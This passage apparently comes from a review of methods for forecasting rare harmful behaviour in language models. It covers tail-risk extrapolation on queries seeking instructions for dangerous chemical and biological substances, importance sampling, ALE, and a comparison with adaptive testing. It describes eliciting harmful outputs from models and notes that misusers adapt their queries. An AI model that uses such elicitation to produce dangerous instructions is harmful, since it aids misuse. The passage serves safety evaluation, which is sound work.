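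The line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻³. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It should fall to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and to 1.69 for 100,000. A developer could then expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to elicit the behaviour about 2 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the riskiest query in the test.

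Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average miss was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

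Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution, but people who try to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make its tail risk easier to forecast.

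### How this differs from adaptive testing

All these methods share a principle with adaptive testing, which is to spend effort where a result is most informative. An adaptive test runs items that the model has about an even chance of solving. Importance sampling favours inputs or answers that are likely to be failures, ALE grades answers where amplification has made failures common, and the forecasts depend on the ten riskiest queries. But the methods estimate different quantities, for different sets of inputs:

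| | Quantity estimated | Inputs it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive test | Ability | The calibrated items |
| Kim and colleagues | Rate of wrong majority votes | All variants of a template, equally likely |
| ALE | Chance of a failed answer | One fixed prompt in each test |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest risk among many queries | Queries written by a model for the test |

Adaptive testing and importance sampling also correct for selective sampling in different ways. An adaptive test relies on item parameters estimated from other models, and if those are wrong, adding items may not fix the result. Importance sampling uses selection probabilities that the tester set and knows exactly. If Q includes some of P, a poor choice of Q makes the estimate noisier, but the error still shrinks as the sample grows. But ALE's line and the forecasts will be wrong at any sample size if the curve bends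 outside the measured range.

A failure rate also changes with P, even if the model stays the same. In the example with ten values, if users choose the value 7 in 30 percent of their questions instead of 10 percent, the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The tester can calculate the new rate from the same runs by changing the weights, but first has to know what users ask. OpenAI has a simulation that uses prompts resembling those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.
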